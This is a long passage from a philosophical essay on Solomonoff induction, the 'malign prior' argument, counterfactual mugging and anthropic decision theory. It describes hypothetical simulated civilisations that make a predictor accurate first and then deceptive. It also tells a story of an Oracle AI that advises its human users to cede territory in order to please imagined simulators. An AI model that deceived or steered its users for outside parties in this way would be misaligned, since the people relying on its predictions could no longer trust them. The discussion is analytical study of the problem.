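where the sum covers the programs $p$ that make $U$ print a string beginning with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. (The sum leaves out any program whose opening part already does the job, so that adding useless bits to the end of a program doesn't count as a new one.) Roughly, this is the chance that $U$ would print $x$ if we fed it coin tosses in place of a program.

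The probability that the next bit is 1 is then $\lambda_U(x1)/\lambda_U(x)$. In effect, the predictor discards every program whose output has clashed with the data and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so if two programs both fit the data so far and one is 20 bits shorter, the shorter one has 2²⁰ (about a million) times the weight.

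*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a closely related definition, which also allows hypotheses that give only probabilities for the next bit. If a computable process generates the data, the predictions become accurate with enough observations. To see why, suppose the predictor's loss at each step is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what then happened, so a probability of 1/1,000 means a loss of about 10 bits. If a program of length $K$ describes the true process, that program contributes at least a $2^{-K}$ share of the prior. Over all time, the predictor can therefore lose at most $K$ bits more than somebody who knew the process from the start.

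This guarantee is excellent on average, but it doesn't restrict when the errors occur. If $K$ is 500, it allows 25 predictions in which the predictor gives the truth a probability of only one in a million, and one of these could be the prediction its owners care most about.

Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually print $x$. No general method can determine whether a program that has printed nothing for a long time will ever print anything. Running all the programs for longer raises the total towards the true value, but we never learn how far below it we still are.

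Neth also presents Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable rule for assigning probabilities can learn every computable sequence. For any such rule, one can construct a sequence by working out what the rule predicts at each step and writing the opposite. The sequence is computable because the rule is, but the rule never does better on it than guessing. The universal prior can learn any computable sequence because it gives some weight to all of them.

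The prior also depends on the choice of $U$. Suppose the data so far are ten zeros. On one machine, a program that prints zeros forever might be 8 bits long, and a program that prints ten zeros followed by ones might be 14 bits long. If we ignore all other programs, the chance of another zero is 64/65. On a machine where the two lengths are swapped, the chance is 1/65.

Any universal machine can run programs written for another if it first reads a translator, so the shortest program lengths on two machines differ by no more than the length of the translator. A translator of 100 bits allows the weights to differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. With enough data, predictions based on different machines almost certainly converge. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that this guarantee does not extend to agents that also act on the prior, because they may never try the actions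 that would correct their initial bias.

### How a civilisation gets into the predictions

Christiano's argument concerns predictions that people use to make important decisions. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives the example of a human who will spend a year thinking in a sealed room and then produce an answer. The people outside give the predictor data from a sensor, ask it to predict the answer, and will use its prediction to decide what to do.

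Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a restatement of Christiano's argument, lists four kinds of program that would predict what a person types. A program could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, the entire universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. The universal prior favours short programs regardless of how long they take to run, and the largest simulation may have the shortest program, because describing the beginning of a universe takes far less information than describing the Earth at a particular moment. Most of the program is then needed to pick out one sensor on one planet and read its data in the right format.

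A universe with a civilisation in it may not need a long program either. Xu uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid turn on and off according to a simple rule and can form very complicated patterns. He estimates that it takes about 4 bytes to specify the rule, 8 to specify a starting pattern from which intelligent life develops, and 2 to specify which cell to read and how often. Allowing for error, he suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The figure for the starting pattern is a guess, since nobody has shown that any pattern small enough to fit in 8 bytes leads to life. But Xu thinks the observations of someone using the universal prior for an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information, so even if his estimate were a hundred times too low, specifying the universe would take only a small part of the total.

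The civilisation might discover that its own physics has a very short description. It would then know that the universal prior gives a lot of weight to programs that run its universe and print what happens at some easily specified place. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could control what this program prints by moving iron. This program is long, so it has little weight, but a civilisation could look for the simplest ways to read bits from its universe and control as many of the places they read from as it could.

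The civilisation would also have to decide what to write there. For the program to survive, its output must match some predictor's data exactly. The civilisation doesn't know which predictor it might influence, so suppose it simulates many universes, finds predictors whose owners are about to make important decisions, and picks one at random. If it picks from a million equally likely targets, each has a chance of about $2^{-20}$, which lowers the weight as much as adding 20 bits to the program. It can save bits by ignoring predictors that don't matter to it. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the civilisation's own universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on the important decisions in those universes would save 30 to 40 bits. People in this debate call this saving the "anthropic update".

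An invented example shows how the lengths might compare:

| | Ordinary program | Program containing a civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 200 | 200 |
| Place and format to read from | 300 | 40 |
| Chance that the civilisation tries this | – | 10 |
| Choice of which predictor to match | – | 230 |
| Total in bits | 500 | 480 |

The third row assumes that only one civilisation in a thousand would attempt this. Even so, the civilisation's program has about a million times the weight of the ordinary one. Both have predicted the data correctly so far. If the civilisation now writes a 0 where the true next bit is 1, the predictor gives odds of a million to one on 0, and its owners act on that prediction. When they see the true bit, the predictor discards the civilisation's program and uses the ordinary one, but they have already acted. The predictor has lost 20 bits on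 that step, well within the 500 that its guarantee allows.

One objection is that a program which predicts correctly and then lies must be longer than one which only predicts correctly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues along these lines that 10 extra bits of instructions for pursuing a goal would divide a theory's prior probability by 1,024, and would also tend to make its predictions worse. This is right about an honest theory to which somebody adds an agenda. In Christiano's argument, however, the program contains laws of physics, and the agenda comes from a civilisation that arises under those laws and decides to be accurate first and deceptive later. The objection may work better for the system that paper proposes, whose theories are networks of causes and effects with few connections. It isn't obvious that such theories could contain a universe that runs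 for billions of years. The paper says that the threat needs more research.

### Could the civilisation control what its program prints?

Michael Cohen accepted much of this but denied that such civilisations make up most of the prior. He considered a machine with working tapes and a separate output tape, which it can write to but never read. The civilisation lives on the working tapes, and nothing there depends on the output tape. For every program that prints 1 when a given event happens, there is an equally short one that contains the same people but prints 0. The people therefore can't discover what their actions print, however intelligent they are.

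In his example, the machine has 80 output instructions, each of which could write 0, write 1 or do nothing. There are $3^{80}$ combinations, so guessing the right one would be equivalent to about 127 extra bits, which would outweigh the 20-bit advantage in the table.

Christiano replied that the civilisation doesn't need to guess the whole rule. Nearly all output rules print rubbish, and these drop out as soon as they clash with the data. The rules that read a particular camera on Earth are an extremely small fraction too, and need a great many extra instructions. The outcome depends on whether more rules read that camera than read something an advanced civilisation could control. The civilisation could write its message in vast numbers of cameras, in patterns of matter the size of stars, and in the most energetic events in the history of its universe, though it would never find out whether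 any of this worked.

This answers the claim that control is impossible, but how much control the civilisation has is still a matter of guesswork. One participant in the debate put numbers on the steps:

| Step | Range in bits | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| A civilisation arises | 10–50 | 18 |
| The program has not yet printed anything | 10–30 | 18 |
| The civilisation guesses well about the output | 18–150 | 40 |
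| It decides to imitate predictors' data | 8–35 | 15 |
| It decides to deceive them later | 1–12 | 5 |

The best guesses for the civilisation add up to 96 bits. The alternative is a program that makes the anthropic update directly, by working out which data important predictors are likely to see, with no civilisation to deceive anyone. The best guess for its length was 30 bits, which would give it $2^{66}$ times as much weight. But its range was 18 to 100 bits, and the civilisation's range adds up to between 47 and 277, so either could be shorter. Christiano thought the direct program would be much longer than a simple universe, because it is hard to describe a programming language within itself. Cohen thought the civilisation would face the same difficulty.

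The second step in the table matters because the simplest ways of reading a universe start at the beginning, before any life exists, and a civilisation that arises later can't change what its program has already printed. Xu replies that the program doesn't have to start reading then. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so specifying a late start may take few extra bits. An ordinary program also needs bits to specify when the camera starts recording. Another suggestion is a program that prints nothing until a certain unlikely pattern appears, which would give the civilisation unlimited time to prepare.

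### A post that partly changes its author's mind

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes its author's former view that the universal prior weighs the evidence correctly. On that view, if the prior gives a high probability to our being at the mercy of some other civilisation, we should too, and there is no attack to worry about.

The author came to doubt this because the universal prior doesn't account for the predictor being part of the universe. We know that whatever makes our predictions must run on something, such as a brain or a computer. A program in the universal prior has to use bits to specify this, since the data could just as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. Suppose the predictor is in a universe called Predictoria and the civilisation is in one called Adversaria. The civilisation only wants to influence decision-makers, so it ignores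 stars and dust clouds, and its program needs no extra bits for much of the description of where the data come from.

The question is then whether this saves more bits than it takes to describe Adversaria. Wei Dai, whom the post quotes, suggests a case in which the two universes have the same laws and differ only in how they begin. The shortest programs then have lengths of roughly

$$K(P) + K(I_P \mid P) + K(\text{planet}) \quad\text{and}\quad K(P) + K(I_A \mid P) + K(\text{copy}),$$

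where $K$ is the length of the shortest description, $P$ is the shared laws, and $I_P$ and $I_A$ are the two sets of starting conditions. The last terms are for finding the predictor's planet in Predictoria, or a copy of it that Adversaria has made. If all the terms are about equal, each copy has about as much weight as the original. A trillion copies together then have as much weight as a single program 40 bits shorter. (This version relies on simulators like those discussed earlier, who run copies of our world and interfere with them.)

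The author concludes that the argument isn't obviously wrong but depends on many conditions. Adversaria must have simple laws and develop intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a very late time may take many bits. Its inhabitants need enough computing power to run all these simulations, and may have to coordinate with other civilisations that are trying the same thing. They must also care a great deal about universes that have no effect on theirs, which the author suspects is a philosophical mistake.

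The hypothesis also loses weight if nothing strange happens. Suppose it gives a one-half chance that Adversaria will interfere at each important moment. After 20 such moments without interference, it has lost 20 bits, as much as the whole advantage in the first table. Dai answers that Adversaria can stop each simulation after interfering in it and use the computing power for a new copy that matches the undisturbed history up to the present. The total weight of the copies then need not fall. The author still guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'" and doesn't know whether the question matters outside theory.

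### What the civilisation has to gain

Nothing the predictor's owners do with the skewed prediction will change anything in the civilisation's own universe. A civilisation that cares about other worlds only because they affect its own therefore has no use for this influence. A civilisation has a reason to skew the prediction only if it cares about the predictor's universe for its own sake, such as wanting more people there to flourish, or if someone will give it something in return.

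Christiano imagined how such an interest might develop. After studying physics for a very long time, the inhabitants of some universe find that their laws form a very short program in a language that nobody there would have thought natural, but that other civilisations use to define universal priors. The inhabitants take this as a sign that they may exist mainly in somebody else's calculations. They already cared somewhat about the worlds where people do such calculations, and they now decide to use a very small part of their resources to influence those worlds.

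The same discovery might give a purely indirect civilisation a reason to care about the predictor. If the predictor is running its world and will stop when the program makes a mistake, the civilisation has a reason to go on making accurate predictions for ever. Cohen pointed out that such a civilisation should carry on as normal, since its output must have matched the data so far, and that deceiving the predictor would be suicide. So only a civilisation that places terminal value on something outside its own world has a reason to deceive the predictor for its own purposes, and that value has to outweigh whatever it loses by being switched off.

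Even a civilisation with the right values might have better uses for its computers. It would have to simulate a great many universes in enough detail to predict what particular sensors will record, and it could use the same computing power to run happy lives at home. Xu replies that a civilisation could do much of this work once for a very large number of targets, and that civilisations in universes with plenty of computing power may easily be able to spare it. He admits that the work takes much more computing power if the prediction depends on exact historical details. The predictor's owners could exploit this by letting such details determine which universal machine they use. A civilisation that couldn't predict their choice would lose most of the anthropic update.

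Many civilisations might try to influence the same decision, with different aims. If their efforts cancelled out, they might not bother. Xu thinks the simplest civilisation would usually dominate, because weight falls steeply with program length. A civilisation whose program is 10 bits shorter than its rival's has about a thousand times the weight. Civilisations of equal weight could agree to take turns, each acting on only 1 per cent of occasions.

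Opposing influences wouldn't restore the correct prediction. In the earlier example, the ordinary program has about a millionth of the weight. If half the remaining weight belonged to civilisations that print 0 and half to civilisations that print 1, the predictor would give 0 and 1 a probability of one half each, which is no help in deciding what to do. Competition protects the predictor only if it stops civilisations from trying to influence the prediction. But if few try, each attempt has more influence, which gives others a reason to start.

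Xu mentions that the problem might also disappear if people everywhere noticed the danger and refused to base decisions on the universal prior, because nobody would then gain anything by manipulating it. This would fail if some civilisations were slow to notice, or had so much computing power that they began using an approximation of the prior as soon as they thought of it.

### Does the influence count as causal?

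Even if the predictor's owners care only about their own world, they may have a reason to worry about these civilisations. Suppose a correct prediction would lead them to a choice worth 100 and a distorted one to a choice worth 40. If their credence is 0.05 that a civilisation's program dominates the prediction, that civilisation's decision to deceive them seems to have an indirect value of 0.05 × (40 − 100) = −3.

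Whether this is indirect value, as defined at the start, depends on how the predictor works. If it runs the civilisation's program, the civilisation is a process in the predictor's hardware, and its members' decisions help cause what appears on the screen. This is ordinary causation from a simulated world to the world of the people running the simulation, so the figure of −3 is correct.

But a machine could also reason about the program without running it, in which case it contains no civilisation. If such a civilisation exists in another universe, no signal from it reaches the machine, so its decisions have no effect on the screen. The prediction comes entirely from the machine's own computation. Similarly, someone who avoids a street because she expects an ambush takes a different route whether or not anyone is waiting there. In the formula for indirect value, $V_K(x)$ and $V_K(\text{not-}x)$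 are then equal, so the distant civilisation's choice has no indirect value for the owners. The choice may still be evidence, because if the machine is good at working out what such civilisations do, learning that they are all honest would be good news about the prediction. The owners' practical concern, though, is with a fault in a machine in their own world.

The exact universal prior is a harder case, because it is a mathematical object that no physical machine computes. Its value depends on what every program prints, including programs that nobody runs. If a civilisation in one of those programs had chosen differently, the value would have been different, but only in the sense that the sum of the first hundred primes would have been different if 7 had not been prime. Calling this dependence influence is harmless as long as nobody takes it to mean that something travelled from one universe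 to another.

A civilisation that uses causal decision theory and is sure it lives in a separate physical universe has no reason to write messages for predictors it can't affect. But it may be unsure whether it is a process inside a predictor. Suppose it assigns this a probability of 0.001, would then have a 0.01 chance of controlling the predictor's output, and values that control at 50. The attempt then has an expected value of 0.001 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.0005, and the civilisation should make it if that means giving up less than this amount of whatever else it values. A civilisation that also counts what its choice indicates about copies of itself in predictors elsewhere might value the attempt much more.

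A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggested that the predictor's side could defend itself with a better decision theory, because a civilisation would have no reason to try such manipulation on an agent that refuses to give in to it. Another replied that an agent's picture of its situation has to come from its prior, so if the prior is corrupt, the agent applies its decision theory to false beliefs. The agent notices only that its model of the world predicts disaster for most of the available actions. I think the reply is right about an agent that can't tell which of its beliefs come from manipulators. Refusing could help only if the agent adopted that policy in advance and the civilisation could predict that it would keep to it, and a machine that only predicts has no actions with which to refuse.

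### Predictors that somebody could build

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the argument treats the universal prior as something people could use, even though it is uncomputable. A civilisation in a computable universe can't simulate anybody who is using the exact prior. At best it can simulate people who use a practical substitute, and they will probably choose one that favours fast programs, because they won't want to wait while their predictor simulates entire universes. Civilisations would then be unable to affect the predictors they can simulate, even though they could affect the universal prior.

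He added that a civilisation can't learn what to do by simulating a predictor that runs the civilisation's own program, because the simulated copy always lags behind. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the predictor reads a certain bit, the civilisation has long since passed that moment.

Those who replied said that a civilisation doesn't need an exact simulation. If a government consults ten experts, one of them can guess how it will decide whom to trust, and adjust their advice accordingly, without building a copy of the government. A computable prior can also include civilisations. If we consider only programs below a certain length and stop each one after a fixed time, the prior is computable, and with generous enough limits some of its programs will still contain intelligent life.

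nostalgebraist's answer was that small errors of approximation may matter a great deal here. The civilisation has a rough model of a predictor, which has a rough model of the civilisation, and so on, and nobody has shown that the errors stay small. Neth's work gives some support to this worry. Exact universal priors based on different machines converge as the data accumulate, but two computable approximations may disagree for ever. Knowing that someone approximates the universal prior therefore isn't enough to predict what they will predict. One would have to know which approximation they use.

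The best-known way of favouring fast programs is the *speed prior* of Schmidhuber (2002), who complained that the universal prior can give high probability to data that are extremely hard to compute. In the version that Xu describes, a program's weight is divided by its running time, so each doubling of the time counts as one extra bit. If the civilisation's program takes $2^{150}$ steps and an ordinary forecasting program takes $2^{40}$, the civilisation's program must be more than 110 bits shorter to have the greater weight, but in the earlier table it was only 20 bits shorter.

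That would exclude most simulated universes, but perhaps not every kind of manipulation. A review posted in response to Xu's essay argues that the problem can arise with any predictor, not just Solomonoff's, that prefers simple explanations, judges them directly by how well they account for its own observations, and is clever enough to work out what kinds of civilisation are common. Such a predictor could conclude that it is probably in some civilisation's simulation without simulating that civilisation in detail. Somebody replied that people rarely act on such arguments, and would need extraordinary confidence in a theory about other universes before it could persuade them to hurt their families. The reply also suggested that it might be possible to build a machine that stops and asks for guidance when it meets such a conflict.

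*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* tells a story about a predictor of this more practical kind. Humans are in a territorial dispute with aliens and ask an honest AI, the Oracle, whether their president will be satisfied in ten years if they fight, and if they give in. Ordinary reasoning suggests that the humans would win the war and be glad they fought. But the Oracle realises that it would take little compute to simulate an Oracle at this moment, along with only what it observes. It concludes that it is probably in such a simulation, that the simulators want to influence real Oracles, and that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human ones. It therefore expects the simulators to show it a satisfied president if it recommends giving in, and an unhappy one if it recommends war.

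Suppose the Oracle is 99 per cent sure of this. In the real world, the president would be satisfied with probability 0.9 after a war and 0.2 after giving in. The Oracle then reports a probability of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.992 for giving in and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for war. If the Oracle is in the real world, it advises giving away territory to please simulators who have no effect on that world, much as Nelson's hostile AI would spare humanity for a reward it would never receive.

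The post attributes the mistake partly to the humans' asking for a probability. They care much more about making the right choice if their world is real, because a great deal of space and many lives then depend on it. If a good outcome in the real world matters a million times as much as one in a small simulation, giving in scores 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000,000, or about 2,001, and war scores 9,000. The humans should therefore fight, even if they accept all of the Oracle's probabilities.

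People may also have good reason not to accept the Oracle's conclusions. A farmer in the disputed territory could argue that nobody who wanted to influence Oracles would bother to simulate his life in detail, so his existence is evidence against the Oracle's theory. The Oracle can't use this evidence, because a simulation containing only the Oracle could still include a message from the farmer.

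## Paying for a coin toss that went the other way

The Oracle gave bad advice because it thought it was probably in a simulation. The same suspicion can give an agent a reason to pay for a prize that no one around it will receive. Vladimir Nesov described the case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An honest and perfectly accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid it $100 after tails. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for the $100. You first hear about this arrangement when the predictor tells you that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

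Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value, in dollars, of

$$0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950,$$

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But you have already heard the result. Paying now is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay. You didn't know about the offer beforehand, so you couldn't have signed a contract to pay. You will never meet the predictor again. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic. Even if quantum mechanics splits reality into many branches, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them, so few versions of you saw heads.

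According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both advise you to refuse to pay. Under causal decision theory, the reason is that paying doesn't cause anything good. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, but here you already know how the coin landed, so paying can't be evidence that you will receive money. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for paying if the predictor keeps returning with the same offer, but a causal reasoner would also pay in that case, since paying today would raise the chance of a prize tomorrow.

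Many of Nesov's readers said that they would still pay. One asked people to imagine that the coin lands heads and the predictor apologises, saying it would have given them $10,000 if they were the sort of person who pays. They would wish they were, and the only way to be that sort of person is to pay when the coin lands tails. Another reader imagined that while you are out, a neighbour spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery, and the other ticket wins. Most people would feel that they owe the neighbour $100. Somebody replied that this case is different because you have to go on living next door to the neighbour.

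### Caring about the heads world, or keeping to a policy

You might pay because you care, for its own sake, about the world in which the coin landed heads. Suppose this world exists and a dollar for your counterpart there is worth $w$ dollars to you. If your decision determines whether your counterpart gets the 10,000 dollars, you should pay the 100 dollars when $10{,}000w$ is more than 100, so $w$ only has to be above 0.01.

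However, caring about your counterpart in the heads world isn't enough to make you pay. Your payment doesn't cause the predictor to do anything there, so a causal reasoner who loved their counterpart would still keep the $100. You would also have to be willing to act on the correlation between your choice and the prediction made in that world. And if the coin is deterministic, as in Nesov's version, there are hardly any heads worlds to care about.

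*Updateless choice* doesn't require other worlds to causally affect one's own. An updateless agent picks the policy that looked best before its evidence arrived, and keeps to it afterwards. *SUDT*, a toy version of the theory, has a set of possible worlds, a probability for each, and a set of situations in which the agent might have to decide. The agent uses the original probabilities to work out which action in each situation would give the highest average utility across all the worlds. In Nesov's case, the only such situation is being asked for $100, and paying gives the highest average.

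The example in *SUDT* has much higher stakes. A coin has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it does, you must choose between H, which gives humanity a wonderful future, and T, which wipes humanity out. On tails, the predictor saves humanity if you would have chosen T and destroys it if you would have chosen H. A policy of choosing T gives humanity a 99.9 per cent chance of survival, so an updateless agent that sees heads will choose T even though it knows this will kill everyone.

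Such an agent's utility can depend on the home world alone, as in the definition of purely indirect concern, so the agent need not value the tails world very highly. The tails world is another way the agent's own world could have gone. The agent cares only about how its home world turns out, but it averages over all the ways that world could have turned out, including those it now knows did not happen.

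*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the two 0.5s in the calculation come from, when you already know the result of the toss. It answers that they were the right probabilities until the predictor told you the result. An updateless agent keeps using them after that. Someone who thinks a decision should rest on everything you know will object to this.

Defenders of paying can point to a symmetric version, in which the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid after the other result. People who would pay in both cases are certain to gain $9,900, and people who would refuse in both get nothing. But you don't have to be updateless to pay in this version. If you know that you would reason the same way after either result, your payment is evidence that you are about to receive $10,000. The evidence is weaker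 if the predictor asks for $100 after heads and $200 after tails, because you might then pay only the smaller sum.

The choice of starting point also matters. A reader of Nesov's post invented "No-mega", a second predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. If you expect to meet No-mega with probability $p$ and Nesov's predictor otherwise, paying is the better policy only if

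$$4{,}950\,(1-p) > 10{,}000\,p,$$

which means that $p$ must be below about 0.33. Other readers replied that No-mega is irrelevant once Nesov's predictor is standing in front of you. An updateless agent can't simply say that, since it isn't supposed to revise its probabilities in the light of whom it has met. It has to argue that No-mega was always much less likely to affect it than the predictor in the story. That seems reasonable, but it shows that the agent's decision depends on probabilities from before it knew anything about either of them.

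### Worlds that are neither real nor simulated

In an online discussion about simulated worlds, Nesov made the bolder claim that a world can matter to an agent even if it isn't real, nobody simulates it and it isn't logically consistent. What matters to an agent depends on its preferences, and he saw no reason why these must be limited to things that exist. He allowed that simulated worlds often matter less, just as an outcome that requires a thousand coins to land the same way usually matters less than all the other outcomes together. But if a world matters a little because somebody simulates it through a very unlikely series of events, he doubted that it must stop mattering when nobody does.

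One might ask how an agent could affect a world like this without simulating it. Another participant answered with a variant of the coin toss. After heads, the predictor would have given you a month's all-expenses-paid holiday anywhere you liked. Nobody simulates the holiday or even works out where you would have gone. You might still find the idea so attractive that you pay $100 after tails.

This is a good answer to the question about simulation, because you can take a world into account while knowing very little about it. It is weaker evidence that an unreal world can have terminal value. An updateless agent would pay for the holiday because it wanted one for itself and, before the toss, the policy of paying gave it a good chance of getting one. The predictor might also still simulate *you*. It can predict whether you will pay without simulating a beach, but it may have to simulate you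 being asked.

A related argument concerns the digits of pi. You would probably spend a penny today to save your family if some remote digit of pi is even, and another penny to save them if it is odd. You seem to care about both cases, even though one is mathematically impossible. But you don't know which one, so this is ordinary uncertainty about your own world. A clearer example of Nesov's claim would be someone who calculated the digit, found it was odd, and then paid to save their family in the case where it was even.

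### If you may be the simulation

Suppose the predictor predicts what you will do by simulating you. If the coin lands heads, it simulates you being told that the coin landed tails and asked for $100, and it gives the real you $10,000 if the simulated you pays. The simulated you can't tell that it is in a simulation. So when you are asked for $100, you can't be sure whether you are the real person after tails or the simulated person after heads.

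If you are simulated, your payment causes your counterpart outside to receive $10,000. If you are real, it loses you $100. With a credence of $q$ that you are simulated, and ignoring the simulated $100, a causal reasoner should pay if

$$10{,}000\,q > 100\,(1-q),$$

which holds when $q$ is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. An acausal reason for paying has become a causal one, and even a weak suspicion about the predictor's methods is enough.

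Elga argues in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* that if you learn that somebody has made a duplicate of you, you should think you are as likely to be the duplicate as the original. If the predictor simulates you once after heads and never after tails, one person hears the request in each case, and a credence of $q$ = 0.5 seems right. Paying is then worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, the same as the policy was worth before the toss.

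The predictor might instead run the simulation before it tosses the coin. You could then be simulated before heads, simulated before tails, or real after tails. If you are simulated before tails, paying has no effect on what anyone receives. So if you give each case a credence of one third, paying is worth (10,000 − 100)/3 = 3,300. The value has changed but is still positive, so you should still pay.

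(The predictor is supposed to be honest, and it told you that the coin landed tails. This doesn't prove that you are real, because the coin in the simulation did land tails. If you somehow knew that the statement was true of the coin outside as well, then your payment could no longer gain anyone anything, and a causal reasoner would refuse.)

### What the simulated person has to want

This argument depends on an unstated assumption that the simulated person, who pays, cares about somebody else getting the $10,000. The simulation may stop as soon as it has served its purpose, and even if it continues, no money arrives inside it.

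Let $w$ again be the value to you of a dollar that your counterpart outside receives. A causal reasoner should pay if

$$10{,}000\,w\,q > 100\,(1-q).$$

If $w$ is 1, the threshold for $q$ is still 1/101. If $w$ is 0.01, it rises to one half. If $w$ is zero, no credence short of certainty makes paying better than refusing, and at certainty the two are equal. (If simulated dollars are worth something to the simulated person, refusing is better even then.)

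If you are simulated and pay for your counterpart's sake, you place terminal value on something outside the level you live in, like the AI that wanted a paperclip factory in the simulators' universe. The simulation provides the causal link that was missing when we supposed that you cared about a separate heads world, but you still need to care about somebody else's world. An agent with purely indirect concern for other worlds would refuse to pay, unless the predictor also rewarded the simulated agent, as the simulators in Nelson's plan reward a hostile AI.

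This condition is easy to meet for someone who would give the whole $10,000 to famine relief. They want hungry people outside the simulation to have food, and would have no reason to want this less if they discovered that they were simulated. The condition is harder for a selfish person to meet. A simulation of a miser has the miser's memories and wants money "for me", but it isn't obvious that this includes money for the original.

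An agent that may be simulated has at least two candidates for its home world, the simulation and the world outside it. If its goal concerns the outside world even when it lives in the simulation, then it values something in another world. This holds even if one avoids the word "terminal" by saying that such a person's home world was the outside world all along.

### How far the conversion works

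*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies when causal decision theory (CDT) can reach the policy that looked best in advance by changing the agent's beliefs about where it is. In the paper's model, an agent's policy gives each action a probability, and parts of its surroundings, called dependants, behave in ways that depend on this policy. An exact copy of the agent follows the same policy, while a less accurate predictor may depend on it more loosely. Under the basic rule for the agent's beliefs, called generalised thirding, its credence that it is in a given position is proportional to the number of times it expects an instance of itself to be there.

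The test for a policy is whether it is *ratifiable*. This means that if the agent expects to follow the policy, no other action would cause a better result. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had shown in 1997 that when every dependant is an exact copy, the policy that looked best in advance is always ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues extend this result in three ways:

- It still holds if a dependant works like a predictor that simulates the agent a fixed number of times, with the simulations acting independently, and then responds to what they did.
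- It also holds if the dependant's behaviour is a differentiable function of the policy, so that it changes smoothly as the policy changes. Nobody has to run a simulation. The agent assigns itself some credence of being the dependant, and a larger one if the dependant responds more strongly to its policy.
- If the behaviour is continuous but may have corners, we can approximate it with simulations. As the approximation improves, some sequence of ratifiable policies approaches the policies that looked best in advance.

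These results show that causal reasoning can *permit* the best policy, but it may permit others too. A policy is ratifiable if no small shift towards any action would raise its expected value. In one of their examples, a woman faces a prisoner's dilemma against her twin. Her best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88 and her worst is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, yet both are ratifiable.

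Something similar can happen with the coin toss. Suppose the predictor asks for $101 after tails and would have given only $100 after heads, so that always paying loses 50 cents on average. After heads, it runs two simulations and gives out the money only if both pay. Your credence that you are simulated is then 2/3. If you expect the other simulation to pay, your own payment secures the $100, and its value is

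$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 100 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 101 = 33.$$

So paying is ratifiable, even though it is a losing policy. Refusing is ratifiable too, because if you expect the other simulation to refuse, your payment achieves nothing. Now suppose the predictor picks one of the simulations at random and responds only to that one. If you are simulated, your payment then matters only half the time, so paying is worth 2/3 × 50 − 1/3 × 101, or about −0.33, and you should refuse whatever you expect the other simulation to do. Whether you should pay therefore depends on how the predictor uses the simulations as well as how many there are.

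The conversion can fail altogether when a dependant's behaviour jumps, for example when a predictor treats people who are certain to pay very differently from people who are 99.9 per cent likely to. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with such a jump, no reasonable beliefs about location make the best policy ratifiable. Here an agent's beliefs are reasonable if it gives some credence to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, thinks that its choice affects what each copy does, and gives no credence to being in a position that nobody will ever occupy.

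The proofs also assume that the agent and its copies can randomise independently. The counterexample for when they can't is a game in which you may pay $1 to open one of two boxes. If a simulation of you opens a box, the predictor puts $3 in the other one. If the simulation opens neither, the predictor puts the $3 in a box at random. If you and the simulation could randomise independently, you should open a box at random, which gains 50 cents on average. If you always do the same thing, any box you open is empty, so the best policy is to open neither, but that policy isn't ratifiable. If you expect the simulation to open neither box, each box has an even chance of containing $3, and a causal reasoner who thinks it might be the real agent will pay $1 to open one.

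Small differences can also break the link. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours, each knows which twin she is, although their choices are as closely connected as before. Similarly, a predictor could simulate you in a room with a green door when the real room has a red one. If the door doesn't affect your decision, the prediction will be just as good, but you will know whether you are real. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow an agent to give some credence to being a dependant that sees different things. This gets the desired result, but it is strange to believe this when you can see that the door is red.

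Their model also has the hidden condition built in. It assigns a utility to the final outcome of the whole problem, and the agent uses this same utility wherever it thinks it might be. The model therefore assumes that an agent that thinks it may be a process in the predictor's computer wants the person outside to do well.

### Simulations within simulations

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider AI agents, whose code other people can run, in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*. They explicitly assume the condition that a simulated agent cares only about its effect on the real world, not about what happens in its own simulated world.

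Suppose two such agents face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Letting them watch a single simulation of their game first doesn't get them to cooperate, because agents who have seen a simulation know that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do.

The result changes if the simulated agents also watch a simulation first, and so on down. The device runs each simulation with probability $p$, say 0.99, so the chain eventually ends. An agent sees how many levels are below it but not how many are above. Its credence that it is real is $1-p$, however many levels it has seen.

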